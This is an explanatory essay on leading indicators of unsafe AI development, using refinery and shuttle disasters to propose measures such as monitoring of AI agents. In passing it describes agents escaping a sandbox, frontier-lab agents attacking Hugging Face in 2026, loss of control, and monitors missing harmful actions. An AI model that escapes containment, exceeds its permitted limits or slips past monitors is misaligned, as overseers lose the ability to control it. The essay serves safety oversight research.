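# Leading indicators of unsafe AI development practice before any incident occurs

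## Leading indicators and the shortage of accident data in AI

A leading indicator is a measurement that an organisation takes before an accident to find out whether one has become more likely. Refineries and chemical plants use leading indicators to judge how safe a plant is without waiting for an explosion. Companies that build advanced AI systems also want to know which of their current practices make a serious accident more likely, but they have even less accident data because they have had few such accidents. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from a single refinery accident and the debate that followed it.

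### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that workers restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed into the pipe at the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves, which discharged into a drum and vent stack. The refinery had first installed equipment of this design in the 1950s. Amoco, the previous owner, replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment in 1997, and nobody had ever connected the system to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The liquid shot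 out of the stack, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP's main measure of safety there was the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of injuries per 100 full-time employees. BP counted a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 the site's managers told a visiting BP chief executive that the rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance that year might also be the best ever.

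Other numbers at the same refinery were getting worse. Losses of containment, in which oil, gas or chemicals escape from equipment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The site closed 95 percent of its safety action items in 2002 but 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible dated the decline to 2003, when the site dropped the closure rate from its bonus formula. The CSB found that BP's refining executives considered intervening but held back because injury rates had improved, even though consultants had reported in January 2005 that workers feared a catastrophe.

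The two sets of numbers could diverge because they measure different hazards. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, trips and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, and a plant can get steadily worse at it without any rise in its injury rate. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins observes that nobody in the airline industry would judge how safely an airline's planes fly by its staff injury rate. An AI company could make the equivalent mistake by treating a decline in complaints about wrong or offensive answers as evidence that its software agents are unlikely to break into other people's computers.

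### What the Baker Panel asked for

At the CSB's urging, BP appointed an outside panel led by former US Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for good process safety. The panel asked BP to develop leading indicators, reasoning that major process accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so past accidents are a poor guide to the next one.

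A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened. A refinery's injury rate is one example, and an AI company might count the customers whose files its agents have destroyed. The panel's example of a leading indicator was the proportion of equipment overdue for inspection. An AI company could use the share of planned safety tests it completed before releasing a model.

A leading indicator may not be enough to warn of an accident. The panel's report includes BP's count of overdue inspections at Texas City, which fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004. The early totals lack a breakdown by type of equipment, so the figures may not be comparable, and 1,788 is still a large number. But a manager who watched only that trend would have seen improvement in the years before the explosion, as did the managers who watched injuries. The panel conceded that equipment can fail even when every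 inspection is up to date.

Leaks gave a clearer warning than BP's injury rate, but the panel classed them as a lagging indicator. Hopkins thinks this shows that the panel misdescribed the problem. The injury rate misled BP because it measured the wrong hazard, and a count of process-related fires and leaks would have served well whether it was called leading or lagging. Hopkins argues that what matters is whether the events are frequent enough to yield a meaningful rate. A large refinery has hundreds of leaks a year but may go decades without an explosion, so leaks can show a trend that explosions are too rare to reveal. The terms "leading" and "lagging" have never had a settled usage. The simplest way to distinguish them is by whether harm has occurred, which makes a leak that hurts nobody a leading indicator.

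### Safeguards, near misses and culture

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to stop a hazard from becoming harm. Examples include the high-level alarm on the Texas City tower and the sandbox, a sealed computing environment in which an AI company tests an agent. Engineers also call safeguards "barriers". In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) note that engineers tend to reserve that word for physical things, while other writers extend it to training, procedures and work permits. The wider sense suits AI better because hardly any of its safeguards are physical.

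Before the 2005 disaster at the Texas City refinery, the stack on the same unit had released flammable material in eight serious episodes. These were near misses, events that could have caused a disaster on that scale but did not. The refinery investigated only two of them as safety incidents. An AI company has a near miss when an agent gets out of its sandbox and reaches the open internet, but staff shut it down before it does any damage.

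"Precursor" is a broader term that covers any event or condition on the path to an accident, including near misses and failed safeguards. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range the gauge could read during more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The computer recorded this, but operators did not report it and managers did not look it up. A comparable precursor at an AI company would be a team running its agents for weeks with monitoring switched off, even if nothing went wrong in that time.

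Safety culture, which lies further back in the chain of causes, is the set of shared assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats danger. Swuste and colleagues stress that researchers cannot observe the assumptions directly and have to infer them from fieldwork, documents and interviews. At Texas City, one visible sign was the habit of ticking off procedure steps that nobody had carried out. In an AI company, a revealing sign might be whether engineers expect a bad safety test result to delay a launch.

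Outsiders have so far had to judge AI companies mostly by their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are their published policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. Because the ratings are based on documents, a company with good habits but a thin framework would score badly.

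Safety climate is easier to measure, because it is what a questionnaire records of workers' views on how much safety matters where they work. The Baker Panel surveyed BP's workforce in 2006 and asked, among other things, whether they were confident that process safety issues were thoroughly investigated. At BP's Texas City refinery, 27 percent of operators disagreed or tended to disagree, compared with 3 percent at its Cherry Point refinery. The closest equivalent in the AI frameworks is a statement by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that it may survey employees for their views on important future developments in AI. This is quite different from asking employees whether they think their own employer is careful.

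A leading indicator needs predictive validity, which is how well a measure taken now separates those who later fail from those who do not. To test whether overdue inspections predict fires, a researcher could rank several dozen refineries by their inspection backlog, wait some years, and check whether those with the largest backlogs had more fires. For AI, a researcher could score companies' safety practices in one year and compare the scores with their incidents in the next. Both tests also require the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the whole group. Even for process plants, Swuste and colleagues found little published empirical research on safety indicators, despite a large literature recommending them.

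### Why AI developers have so little accident data

Part of the difficulty is that only a handful of laboratories work at the frontier of AI, as *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points out. An industry survey in 2004 ranked Texas City 79th of 82 American refineries on mechanical availability, the time its equipment was fit to run. That ranking is meaningful because it compares 82 plants. Hopkins describes a kind of zoom effect, in which a regulator can compute a fatality rate for a whole industry even when each site goes years without a death. There are too few AI developers for combining their data to help much.

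AI systems also change too fast to build up a history. Texas City kept the same basic type of stack for about half a century, even when Amoco replaced the equipment, so the eight earlier releases were warnings about the design that failed in 2005. AI developers replace their leading models within months and revise the safeguards along with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with older industries, where practitioners know the limits of a control from long operating experience. Many AI controls are new, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions.

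Researchers can consult the AI Incident Database and the OECD's similar monitor, but reporting is largely voluntary, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the reports may reflect what drew public attention more than what was likely or severe. Companies also publish little about where and how customers use their models. An analyst who wants to calculate a failure rate therefore lacks both a reliable count of failures and a count of the occasions when one could have happened.

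Refineries leak far more often than they explode, and the leaks are informative because they are small versions of the same event. Some of the harms that people fear from AI may have no small version, and better reporting would not fix that. Ziosi and colleagues cite loss of control, in which operators can no longer direct or stop an AI system, as a risk with no relevant historical data. A system might behave well because it is too weak to get away with anything else, in which case its good behaviour would be poor evidence about a stronger successor. Whether milder episodes would come before loss of control is an open and important question.

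Some accident data now exists for the frontier laboratories. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits in the real world, and in 2026 agents built by a frontier laboratory caused serious incidents that investigators later examined in detail. The best documented is the July hack in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both cover it. A few well-studied cases can show how a failure unfolds, but they are not enough to estimate how often failures occur.

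### What a clean record proves

A developer with no accidents might reply that the absence of accidents is itself the evidence. It is evidence of a limited kind, and statisticians can say how limited. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

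(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

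If an AI company deploys an agent 300 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3/300, or 1 percent. At 100,000 uses a day, that would mean 1,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure. When there are few trials, the exact equation replaces the shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials. By that equation, twenty model releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a 14 percent chance of one at each release. The eight releases from the stack at Texas City, treated as independent trials, would have been compatible with a 31 percent chance of disaster each time.

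The bound is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the method, adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds. For example, if a company multiplies the worst-case failure rates of two independent safeguards, the product is more pessimistic than the nominal 5 percent suggests. This errs on the side of caution, but assuming that two safeguards fail independently usually understates the risk, since one flaw may defeat them both.

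The more serious problem for AI is that the formula assumes the same failure rate in every trial. If one model completes 300 runs without a failure, those are 300 observations of that model. Its successor may be able to find a security hole that the old model would have missed, or may have access to new tools. Strictly speaking, n is zero for the new model. Some of the old evidence may carry over if the two models are similar, but someone has to judge how similar they are in the ways that matter, because the formula does not measure this.

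The bound can also stop applying even if the model doesn't change. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers may test a model with less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. And if a failure needs an unusual trigger that none of the 300 runs contained, the runs were near-copies of one another and provide less information than 300 distinct runs would. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* lists deployment history among the sources of false assurance at AI companies, and the Baker Panel similarly feared that years without an accident would breed complacency at refineries. Most evidence about the next model therefore has to come from sources other than the last model's clean record.

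One way to look for early evidence of unsafe AI development is to examine how a developer runs its organisation, including who can halt a release and what happens to staff who bring bad news. This approach depends on whether anyone can measure such conduct and whether bad conduct precedes accidents. Another approach is to count near misses and failing safeguards, which are more frequent than accidents and closer to the harm than organisational conduct is. It depends on whether small failures share their causes with disasters and whether companies record them honestly. Sceptics argue that no indicator deserves trust for rare disasters, because nobody can check it against events that have hardly ever happened, but they have difficulty saying what developers and regulators should rely on instead.

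## The view that organisational conduct predicts accidents

Sociologists and psychologists who studied disasters after the event came to believe that an observer could have seen many of them coming in the way managers ran the organisation. Laid out as premises, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Dangerous technology usually has several safeguards, so a disaster needs several things to go wrong together. These faults build up over months or years.
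2. Whether an organisation finds and fixes them in time depends on how it handles bad news, deadlines and disagreement.
3. Its handling of these things leaves traces before the accident, in memos, waivers, budgets and reporting lines.
4. Organisations that handle them well have fewer disasters than organisations that handle them badly.

If all these premises are true, someone who reads the traces can tell that a disaster has become more likely. Case studies support the first three premises well. There is much less evidence that well-run organisations have fewer disasters. Without that evidence, the traces are only a record of past conduct and can't be treated as a warning.

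### Incubation and latent failures

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed his theory of disasters in the 1970s from public inquiry reports. According to the retrospective *Barry Turner*, he divided a disaster into six stages. An organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions based on them. During the "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people fail to notice or understand them. Then a triggering event shows that the beliefs were wrong, the disaster begins, rescuers improvise, and the organisation finally revises its beliefs.

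A leading indicator has to work during incubation, while there is something to see and still time to act. Turner gave four reasons why people miss the warnings. They hold rigid assumptions, which lead them to concentrate on a lesser problem or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions go out of date, so that breaking them seems normal, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. A summary of Turner by Andrew Hopkins, which Ansell quotes in *Disaster Incubation*, adds the case where the information is completely unknown. No observer can use information that nobody has, but in the other cases somebody already has it.

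The British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the mistakes of the person at the controls, from latent failures, the poor decisions of designers, procedure writers and senior managers. A latent failure can lie dormant for years until it combines with something else, and Reason compared it to a pathogen that lives in a body without causing illness. In his "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Swuste and colleagues list eleven "basic risk factors" that Groeneweg derived from this idea in 1992, including badly managed maintenance, unworkable procedures and conflicting goals, which an auditor can check for before any accident happens.

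Sidney Dekker, another safety theorist, finds Turner and Reason too mechanical because they still look for the broken part. He instead describes "drift", in which an organisation moves away from its own standards as it adapts to one demand after another. A single inspection may find a broken part, but an observer can see drift only by comparing what the organisation does now with what it used to do.

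### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how both organisations responded when it did.

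| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test the joint opened where the design analysis had it closing | Thiokol scheduled no further tests of the gap. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre objected in writing, but the design stayed |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Managers left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
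| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not work as a backup | NASA listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, then waived its own rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | The tenth flight came back with erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches gone. Flights continued |
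| January 1985 | In the coldest launch so far, hot gas passed a primary ring and heated the one behind it | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring at a rocket nozzle had lost 0.171 inches on an April flight and had never sealed. The second ring had eroded too | Marshall's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

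The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People accept something outside their own rules, nothing terrible happens, and the next time it no longer looks like a violation. This can happen without anyone being reckless. By 1984 the engineers were comparing new damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original expectation of none.

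The warnings were also easier to dismiss at the time than they seem when listed in a table. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The damage on the cold launch of January 1985 fits here, since Thiokol attributed it to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine, and engineers took frequent damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as expected.

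The night before the launch, managers looked at temperature only for the flights with damage, which showed no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones would have been about 1 in 300. The joint was at about 31°F when *Challenger* launched.

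Vaughan gives two further reasons why nobody stopped this. The first is a "culture of production", in which NASA halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second is "structural secrecy". People at the agency knew about the O-rings, but senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers to judge how serious the problem was. The Presidential Commission noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of twenty. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole shuttle programme.

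All these facts were on paper before the accident, as the argument requires. NASA's later history gives the argument some further support. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after foam from its fuel tank struck the wing. Vaughan, who worked for the investigation, found the same pattern of accepted damage, schedule pressure and safety staff who lacked independence. NASA had strengthened its safety organisation after 1986, but the new office never received the direct authority that the Commission wanted, and budget cuts later shrank its staff. The bad conduct had returned before the second disaster, but this is only one repetition, and investigators again identified it afterwards.

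### Four mechanisms in AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Emilio Barkett and three co-authors argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They draw four mechanisms from *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their evidence from AI companies is illustrative and they don't measure anything, but an observer could look for each mechanism.

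**Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle and gradually shifts the burden of proof onto those who want to delay. By the eve of the *Challenger* launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to show that flying was unsafe. At an AI company, an observer could record how often a safety finding has changed a release date, how many days are scheduled between the end of testing and the launch, and whether a model ships by default if nobody objects.

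**False assurance from prior success** is the habit of treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, as NASA did. To detect it, an assessor can record what a company relies on when it argues that a new model is safe. The company shows this habit if most of its argument concerns how earlier models behaved and little of it comes from tests of the new one.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate **structural secrecy** with Three Mile Island, where operators had become used to handling anomalies informally and the information never reached people who could have acted on it. Safety researchers, product teams and executives at AI companies also have different incentives and see different information. An observer with access could follow a few findings through the company and record who received them and how long someone with the power to stop a release took to reply in writing.

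The Boeing case shows the **erosion of independent oversight**. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and agency managers overruled the agency's engineers when they raised concerns. AI developers mostly write, run and enforce their own safety tests. It would be useful to record who chose the tests, who paid any outside testers, whether the testers could publish without permission, and how often the company released a model over the testers' objections.

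Counting completed safety procedures is not enough, because Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every one and still drift towards unsafe practice. NASA's launch review had four tiers, was adversarial by design and was open to all, yet it repeatedly approved the O-rings. Recording what a review has changed is more useful, but a company whose reviews have never delayed a release might have either very good models or a review with no power, and someone would have to read the objections to tell which.

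Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach similar conclusions from a wider set of disasters. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's test performance, and they complain that the AI industry treats such scores as proof of safety. They distrust talk of existential risk from future AI, whereas Barkett and colleagues worry about failures too large to recover from, but the two groups agree about what bad conduct looks like.

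*Unsafe at any AUC* suggests further warning signs. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing assumptions in the risk model, and about two and a half years later rising rates helped to bring it down. The equivalent at an AI company would be loosening a safety test soon after a model failed it. The paper also notes that a system can be unsafe even when each part is safe, so a company that vouches for each filter separately has not shown that they work together. Kroll and colleagues also warn against systems that leave a human user to catch every error and take the blame for any that get through.

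Kroll and colleagues doubt that encouraging staff to speak up is enough. In experiments on group decisions, an appointed devil's advocate has had limited effect when the dissent is not authentic or colleagues regard it as a formality. Sincere dissent can also fail, as it did when engineers objected to the *Challenger* launch and were overruled. Kroll and colleagues think the important thing is whether the organisation agreed in advance to treat a particular concern as decisive. An observer could therefore ask whether a company, before seeing its test results, wrote down which results would stop a release.

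### Careless organisations that have no disaster

The main weakness of this view is that its theorists studied failures. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, complained that inquiries examine only systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Suppose that 100 companies run dangerous technology and 80 of them are under heavy production pressure. Two of those 80 have a disaster, and none of the other 20 do. Both inquiries will find production pressure, but a company under pressure had a 2.5 percent chance of disaster, compared with 2 percent across all 100 companies, so production pressure would have been almost useless as a warning.

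Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They cite as support a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. This finding also helps the critics, because if nearly every organisation normalizes deviance, observers cannot use it to identify those that are about to fail.

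They also concede that the full record of drift exists only after the failure. Departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies are equally consistent with a company that is getting careless and one that is learning under difficult conditions. They propose using the timing of policy revisions to distinguish the two, which outsiders could try on published safety frameworks.

The O-ring history is a partial answer to this concession. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in writing that a joint failure could cost lives, and in October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" An auditor could have read both, but would have had to know where to look. Vaughan points out that the shuttle came back from every mission with anomalies in many parts, and the NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver said that people had thought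 the booster was one of their least worrying components. We can pick out the two memos that mattered because we now know which part failed.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Research on "high-reliability organisations" is a better reply because it starts with organisations that have very few accidents even though their operations are dangerous and complicated. From the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others did fieldwork in such organisations, including naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control. If these organisations behave differently from the ones that fail, conduct may help predict accidents.

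Their habits are specific enough to check. According to Swuste and colleagues, these organisations reward people who report failures and do not blame operators for mistakes. Several people cross-check the information behind a critical decision, and if a team is about to fail at a safety-critical task, another takes over. When something goes wrong, decision-making shifts to the people closest to the problem. Kroll and colleagues add that these organisations value maintenance as well as innovation and investigate small irregularities that others would tolerate.

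High-reliability organisations also work under severe time pressure, which suggests that production pressure alone is a poor indicator. How people respond to an anomaly is a more promising one. NASA calculated how much erosion it could tolerate, whereas a high-reliability organisation would be expected to keep investigating until it understood the cause.

The US Navy offers a comparison within a single organisation. Its SUBSAFE programme assures the quality of work on submarine hulls, and no submarine certified under it has been lost. The USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Kroll and colleagues report that the Navy had shortened the submarine's overhaul by cutting safety-critical work. The comparison is suggestive, but the cause of the sinking is still disputed, and a single loss is not enough to establish a general rule.

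This research has the opposite bias to Turner's, because it selected organisations for their success. Some careless organisations may have the same habits on paper, and luck may explain the success of some careful ones. Swuste and colleagues found no conclusive evidence linking safety culture to a company's safety, although researchers have statistically tested the narrower idea of safety climate.

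It is also unclear how well the habits would transfer to AI. A carrier crew has decades of experience with what a normal landing looks like, and engineers could measure a burnt O-ring with a gauge. With AI systems, as Barkett and colleagues admit, it is often unclear whether strange behaviour is a warning or just how the system normally works, so a company that wants to investigate every anomaly must first decide what counts as one.

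## The view that near misses and failing safeguards predict accidents

A refinery can define anomalies by listing its safeguards in advance and recording every time one fails or has to act. People who favour this approach trust these records more than any evidence about how managers behave, because a failed safeguard can itself help cause an accident. A relief valve that is stuck shut makes the next surge in pressure more dangerous, however well the company treats staff who report bad news.

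Failed safeguards are also much more common than disasters. Suppose three independent safeguards stand between a hazard and a disaster, and each fails one time in ten. In 1,000 dangerous situations, all three will fail in about one, exactly two in about 27 and exactly one in about 243. An organisation that counts safeguard failures therefore has about 271 events to learn from, rather than one disaster. If one safeguard then wears out and starts to fail half the time, disasters become five times as likely, but a few dozen tests of that safeguard would reveal the change, quite possibly before any disaster happened.

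*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Harvard Business Review, 2011) reported that several near misses preceded each disaster and business crisis its authors studied, and that managers ignored or misread most of them. This evidence has the same weakness as Turner's inquiries, since near misses may be just as common in organisations that never have a disaster. Researchers have tested the link more directly by comparing near misses with later deaths in mines.

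The argument applies only to small failures that can lead to the large one, so it does not support using a refinery's injury rate to predict explosions.

### The bow-tie diagram and the four tiers

Engineers use a bow-tie diagram to work out which small failures could lead to an accident. The middle of the diagram shows the moment when people lose control of the hazard, such as when liquid escapes from a tank. A line runs in from the left for each possible cause, crossing the safeguards that could prevent the escape. Other lines run out to the right towards the possible consequences, crossing the safeguards that could limit the damage. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, treats each path through the diagram as one row of slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022).

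An AI company might use agents internally to write and run code, with a second AI model, the monitor, that reads what the agents do and alerts a human reviewer when an action looks harmful. The reviewer can then stop the agent. The event in the middle of this company's bow-tie diagram is an agent beginning an action outside its permitted limits. The causes on the left might include a badly worded instruction or a misleading web page, and the safeguards there include limits on which systems an agent can reach. The safeguards on the right include the monitor, the reviewer and backups. Drawing the diagram would show the company that nearly every path to serious harm passes through the monitor, so preventing that harm depends heavily on whether the monitor works.

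The American Petroleum Institute's standard *Recommended Practice 754* sorts a refinery's indicators into four tiers by how far events have progressed. The refinery examples below come from the matching CCPS guide, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Tier | What it counts | Refinery example | AI company example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events of greater consequence | A fire that costs the company $100,000 or more | An agent destroys customers' data |
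| 2 | Events of lesser consequence | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 | An agent deletes internal files, and staff restore them from a backup |
| 3 | Challenges to safeguards, including near misses | A relief valve fails a bench test | The monitor misses a harmful action that testers planted |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | An audit checks whether workers follow procedures | An audit checks whether reviewers read alerts before closing them |

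Companies calculate event rates for the top two tiers by dividing the number of events by hours worked and multiplying by 200,000, roughly the number of hours 100 people work in a year. They also weight Tier 1 events by severity. An injury that needs more than first aid scores 1 point, an employee's death 9 and several deaths 27.

API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use. According to CCPS, this is because these lower tiers are too specific to each plant for comparisons to mean much. If AI companies copied this arrangement, they would publish the tiers with the fewest events and keep the more informative ones to themselves.

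### How Hopkins chooses an indicator

The tiers have no firm boundary between leading and lagging. CCPS calls Tier 2 events lagging but adds that they act as a leading indicator for Tier 1, and allows near misses to be either. Hopkins thinks that trying to settle such cases is a waste of time. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* he goes through a 2006 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive and finds three types of indicator in it:

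- Type A measures safety activity, such as the share of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule.
- Type B measures the failures that this activity finds, such as the share of alarms that fail their tests.
- Type C measures failures in use, such as alarms that stay silent when something really is wrong.

Under the guide's formal definition, a failed alarm test is a leading indicator, but in one of the guide's examples it is a lagging one. Either way, the failed test means that the plant has been running without a working alarm. Hopkins concludes that an indicator should measure how well the controls work.

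Hopkins prefers to measure failures in use wherever there are enough of them to give a rate, because they show that something has already got past part of the defences. He thinks a company should move back up the chain to tests and activities only when such failures are too rare, and only as far as it must. He gives the example of China's coal mines, which by his figure were killing well over 10,000 miners a year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody would say that safety had improved.

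This rule is harder to apply to the AI company's monitor. A refinery usually finds out when an alarm fails in use, because the tank overflows. If the monitor misses a harmful action, the company finds out only if someone notices it another way. A count of zero misses might mean that the monitor is excellent or that nobody looked, so the company has to rely more on planted tests than a refinery would.

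Hopkins distrusts activity measures most when pay depends on them. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people complete safety training can in good conscience shorten the course, whereas understating how often equipment fails takes some dishonesty. This difference is smaller at an AI company, because its staff both write and run the tests. They can improve the monitor's score by planting easier cases, and might sincerely believe that those cases are more realistic. Someone outside the monitoring team should therefore choose the test cases.

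Some warning signs are too unusual to track as a rate, but Hopkins still wants companies to have a system for reporting and acting on them. Before the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, for example, part of the plant became abnormally cold, and nobody treated this as a warning.

### Leveson's checks on assumptions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks decades of searching for a few indicators that work for every system have achieved little. Just before NASA lost *Columbia*, its shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and none of them helped predict the loss. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she proposes deriving indicators from a safety analysis of each system.

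Every such analysis rests on assumptions about how equipment, workers and managers will behave. Accidents happen when an assumption was wrong from the start or has stopped being true, so each important assumption should have a check that shows when it no longer holds.

Leveson's example is the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, which released toxic methyl isocyanate in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The operating manual required staff to keep the tanks no more than half full and the chemical refrigerated, and they did neither. When they turned off the refrigeration, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the early warning. People had detected the broken assumptions, and an audit two years earlier had recorded most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but nobody had a duty to act and the company never made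 sure that anyone corrected them.

A presentation from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) reduces the method to four steps: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and what they assume, develop indicators, and plan future actions. Leveson distinguishes several kinds of planned action. A shaping action keeps an assumption true, as when the AI company prevents agents from starting unless the monitor is running. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as by keeping backups that agents cannot alter. She also uses "signposts", which are foreseeable changes that trigger a review, such as a new model.

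Leveson decides which assumptions need a check by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She uses plausibility rather than probability because probability estimates for new technology have been so poor. For example, Boeing assumed that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would fail once in 10 million flight hours, but they failed twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

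A yes-or-no test lets many assumptions onto the list, which Leveson accepts may be very long. The list also can't include an assumption that nobody realises they are making. She bases her case for the method on how past accidents happened, and does not compare the later records of companies that did and did not use it.

### A worked example: the monitor

Suppose the AI company argues that its internal agents are safe to use because the monitor will catch harmful actions. The table lists seven assumptions behind that argument. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real company would have to set its own before seeing any results.

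| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor sees everything the agents do | Agent runs that appear in the computing records but not in the monitor's log | Any missing run | The head of infrastructure suspends the agents concerned |
| The monitor recognises harmful actions | Misses in a weekly test of 60 planted harmful actions | Two misses | The head of monitoring limits agents to low-risk tasks until the team finds the cause |
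| People respond in time | Time from a serious alert to a human decision | 10 minutes | The duty manager stops the agent |
| Reviewers use their own judgement | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and time spent on each case | Under 90 percent caught in a month | The head of safety cuts the caseload or adds reviewers |
| Nobody quietly weakens the monitor | Changes to its settings without a second person's approval | One change | The head of security reverses the change and investigates |
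| The agents resemble those in the monitor's tests | New models, tools or permissions | Any such change | The release manager holds the change until staff have repeated the tests |
| Other safeguards still work when the monitor fails | Test cases that get past both the monitor and the limits on agents' access | One case | The chief executive halts high-risk uses |

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends planting errors to check whether reviewers find them. If reviewers approve almost everything, the agents may be behaving well or the reviewers may have stopped reading, and planted errors help show which. The paper also recommends making a named person responsible for safety and setting concrete failure thresholds for stopping a release. A monitor can correctly flag an action but protect no one if people ignore the alert, as happened at OpenAI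 in 2026.

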